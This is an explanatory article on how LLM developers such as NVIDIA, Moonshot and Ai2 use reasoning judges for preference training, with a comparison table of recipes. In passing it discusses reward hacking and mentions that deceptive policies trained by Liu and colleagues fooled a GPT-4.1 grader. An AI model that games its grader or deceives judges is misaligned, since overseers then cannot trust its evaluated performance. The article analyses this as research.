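During training, the policy's reasoning grew much longer even though the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA doesn't regard this as reward hacking, since more thinking may lead to better answers, but most of these prompts didn't need the extra thinking. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt, and an extra bonus for the shortest response if its quality score was near the top. The policy's output became 30% shorter with no loss of accuracy.

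Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) described a similar recipe, with the same base model for the judge and the same three sources of preference data, but its judge compared every pair of responses to each prompt to keep the training signal accurate. With 16 responses, that would take 7.5 times as many comparisons as the circle. The extra comparisons may not be worth the compute, since a seeded knockout trained policies about as well as a full round robin in the ArenaRL experiments.

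### Self-judging and other reasoning judges

Moonshot AI used self-judging for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from 2025. The model compares pairs of its own responses using written criteria, and Moonshot uses the model's attempts at problems with checkable answers to keep its judging accurate. NVIDIA could have tried something similar, because it had taught Nemotron 3 Nano during fine-tuning to pick the best of several solutions, but it used the much larger separate judge for preference training.

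Developers of closed models publish less about their methods. Liu and colleagues cite one example, a 2024 OpenAI project that used a reasoning model as the judge in safety training.

| Model | Labeller | Who wrote the responses | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Prompted judge | The starting model and a pool of others | DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference stage | None; the stronger model's response always wins | Two Qwen3 models | DPO |
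| Nemotron 3 Nano | Trained reasoning judge, in a circle | The current policy | Reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Trained reasoning judge, all pairs | The policy | Reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2 | The model itself | The policy | Reinforcement learning |

### What a recipe can show

A published recipe shows that a method worked well enough for the developer to release the resulting model. It rarely shows that the method beat the alternative, because that would require training the model a second time with a different labeller. NVIDIA used a judge because other researchers had found that judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and reduce reward hacking. Its account of the preference stage includes no run with a reward model, so the recipe adds little to the evidence from that research.

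The finished model's scores don't supply the missing evidence. *Nemotron 3 Nano* scored 67.7% on Arena-Hard-V2, against 57.8% for a Qwen3 model of similar size. But its training also included 18 million fine-tuning examples and two stages of reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards, any of which could explain the lead. The grader was GPT-4.1, and one of the deceptive policies trained by Liu and colleagues had fooled it on the same benchmark.

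Ai2's fine-tuning test is more informative because Ai2 changed one part of the recipe and reported the result. A similar test for labellers would train the same starting model on the same prompts, once with a reward model and once with a judge, using the same number of GPU-hours for each. The reward model run could use its hours to sample more responses or train for longer, while the judge run would use them for the judge's reasoning.
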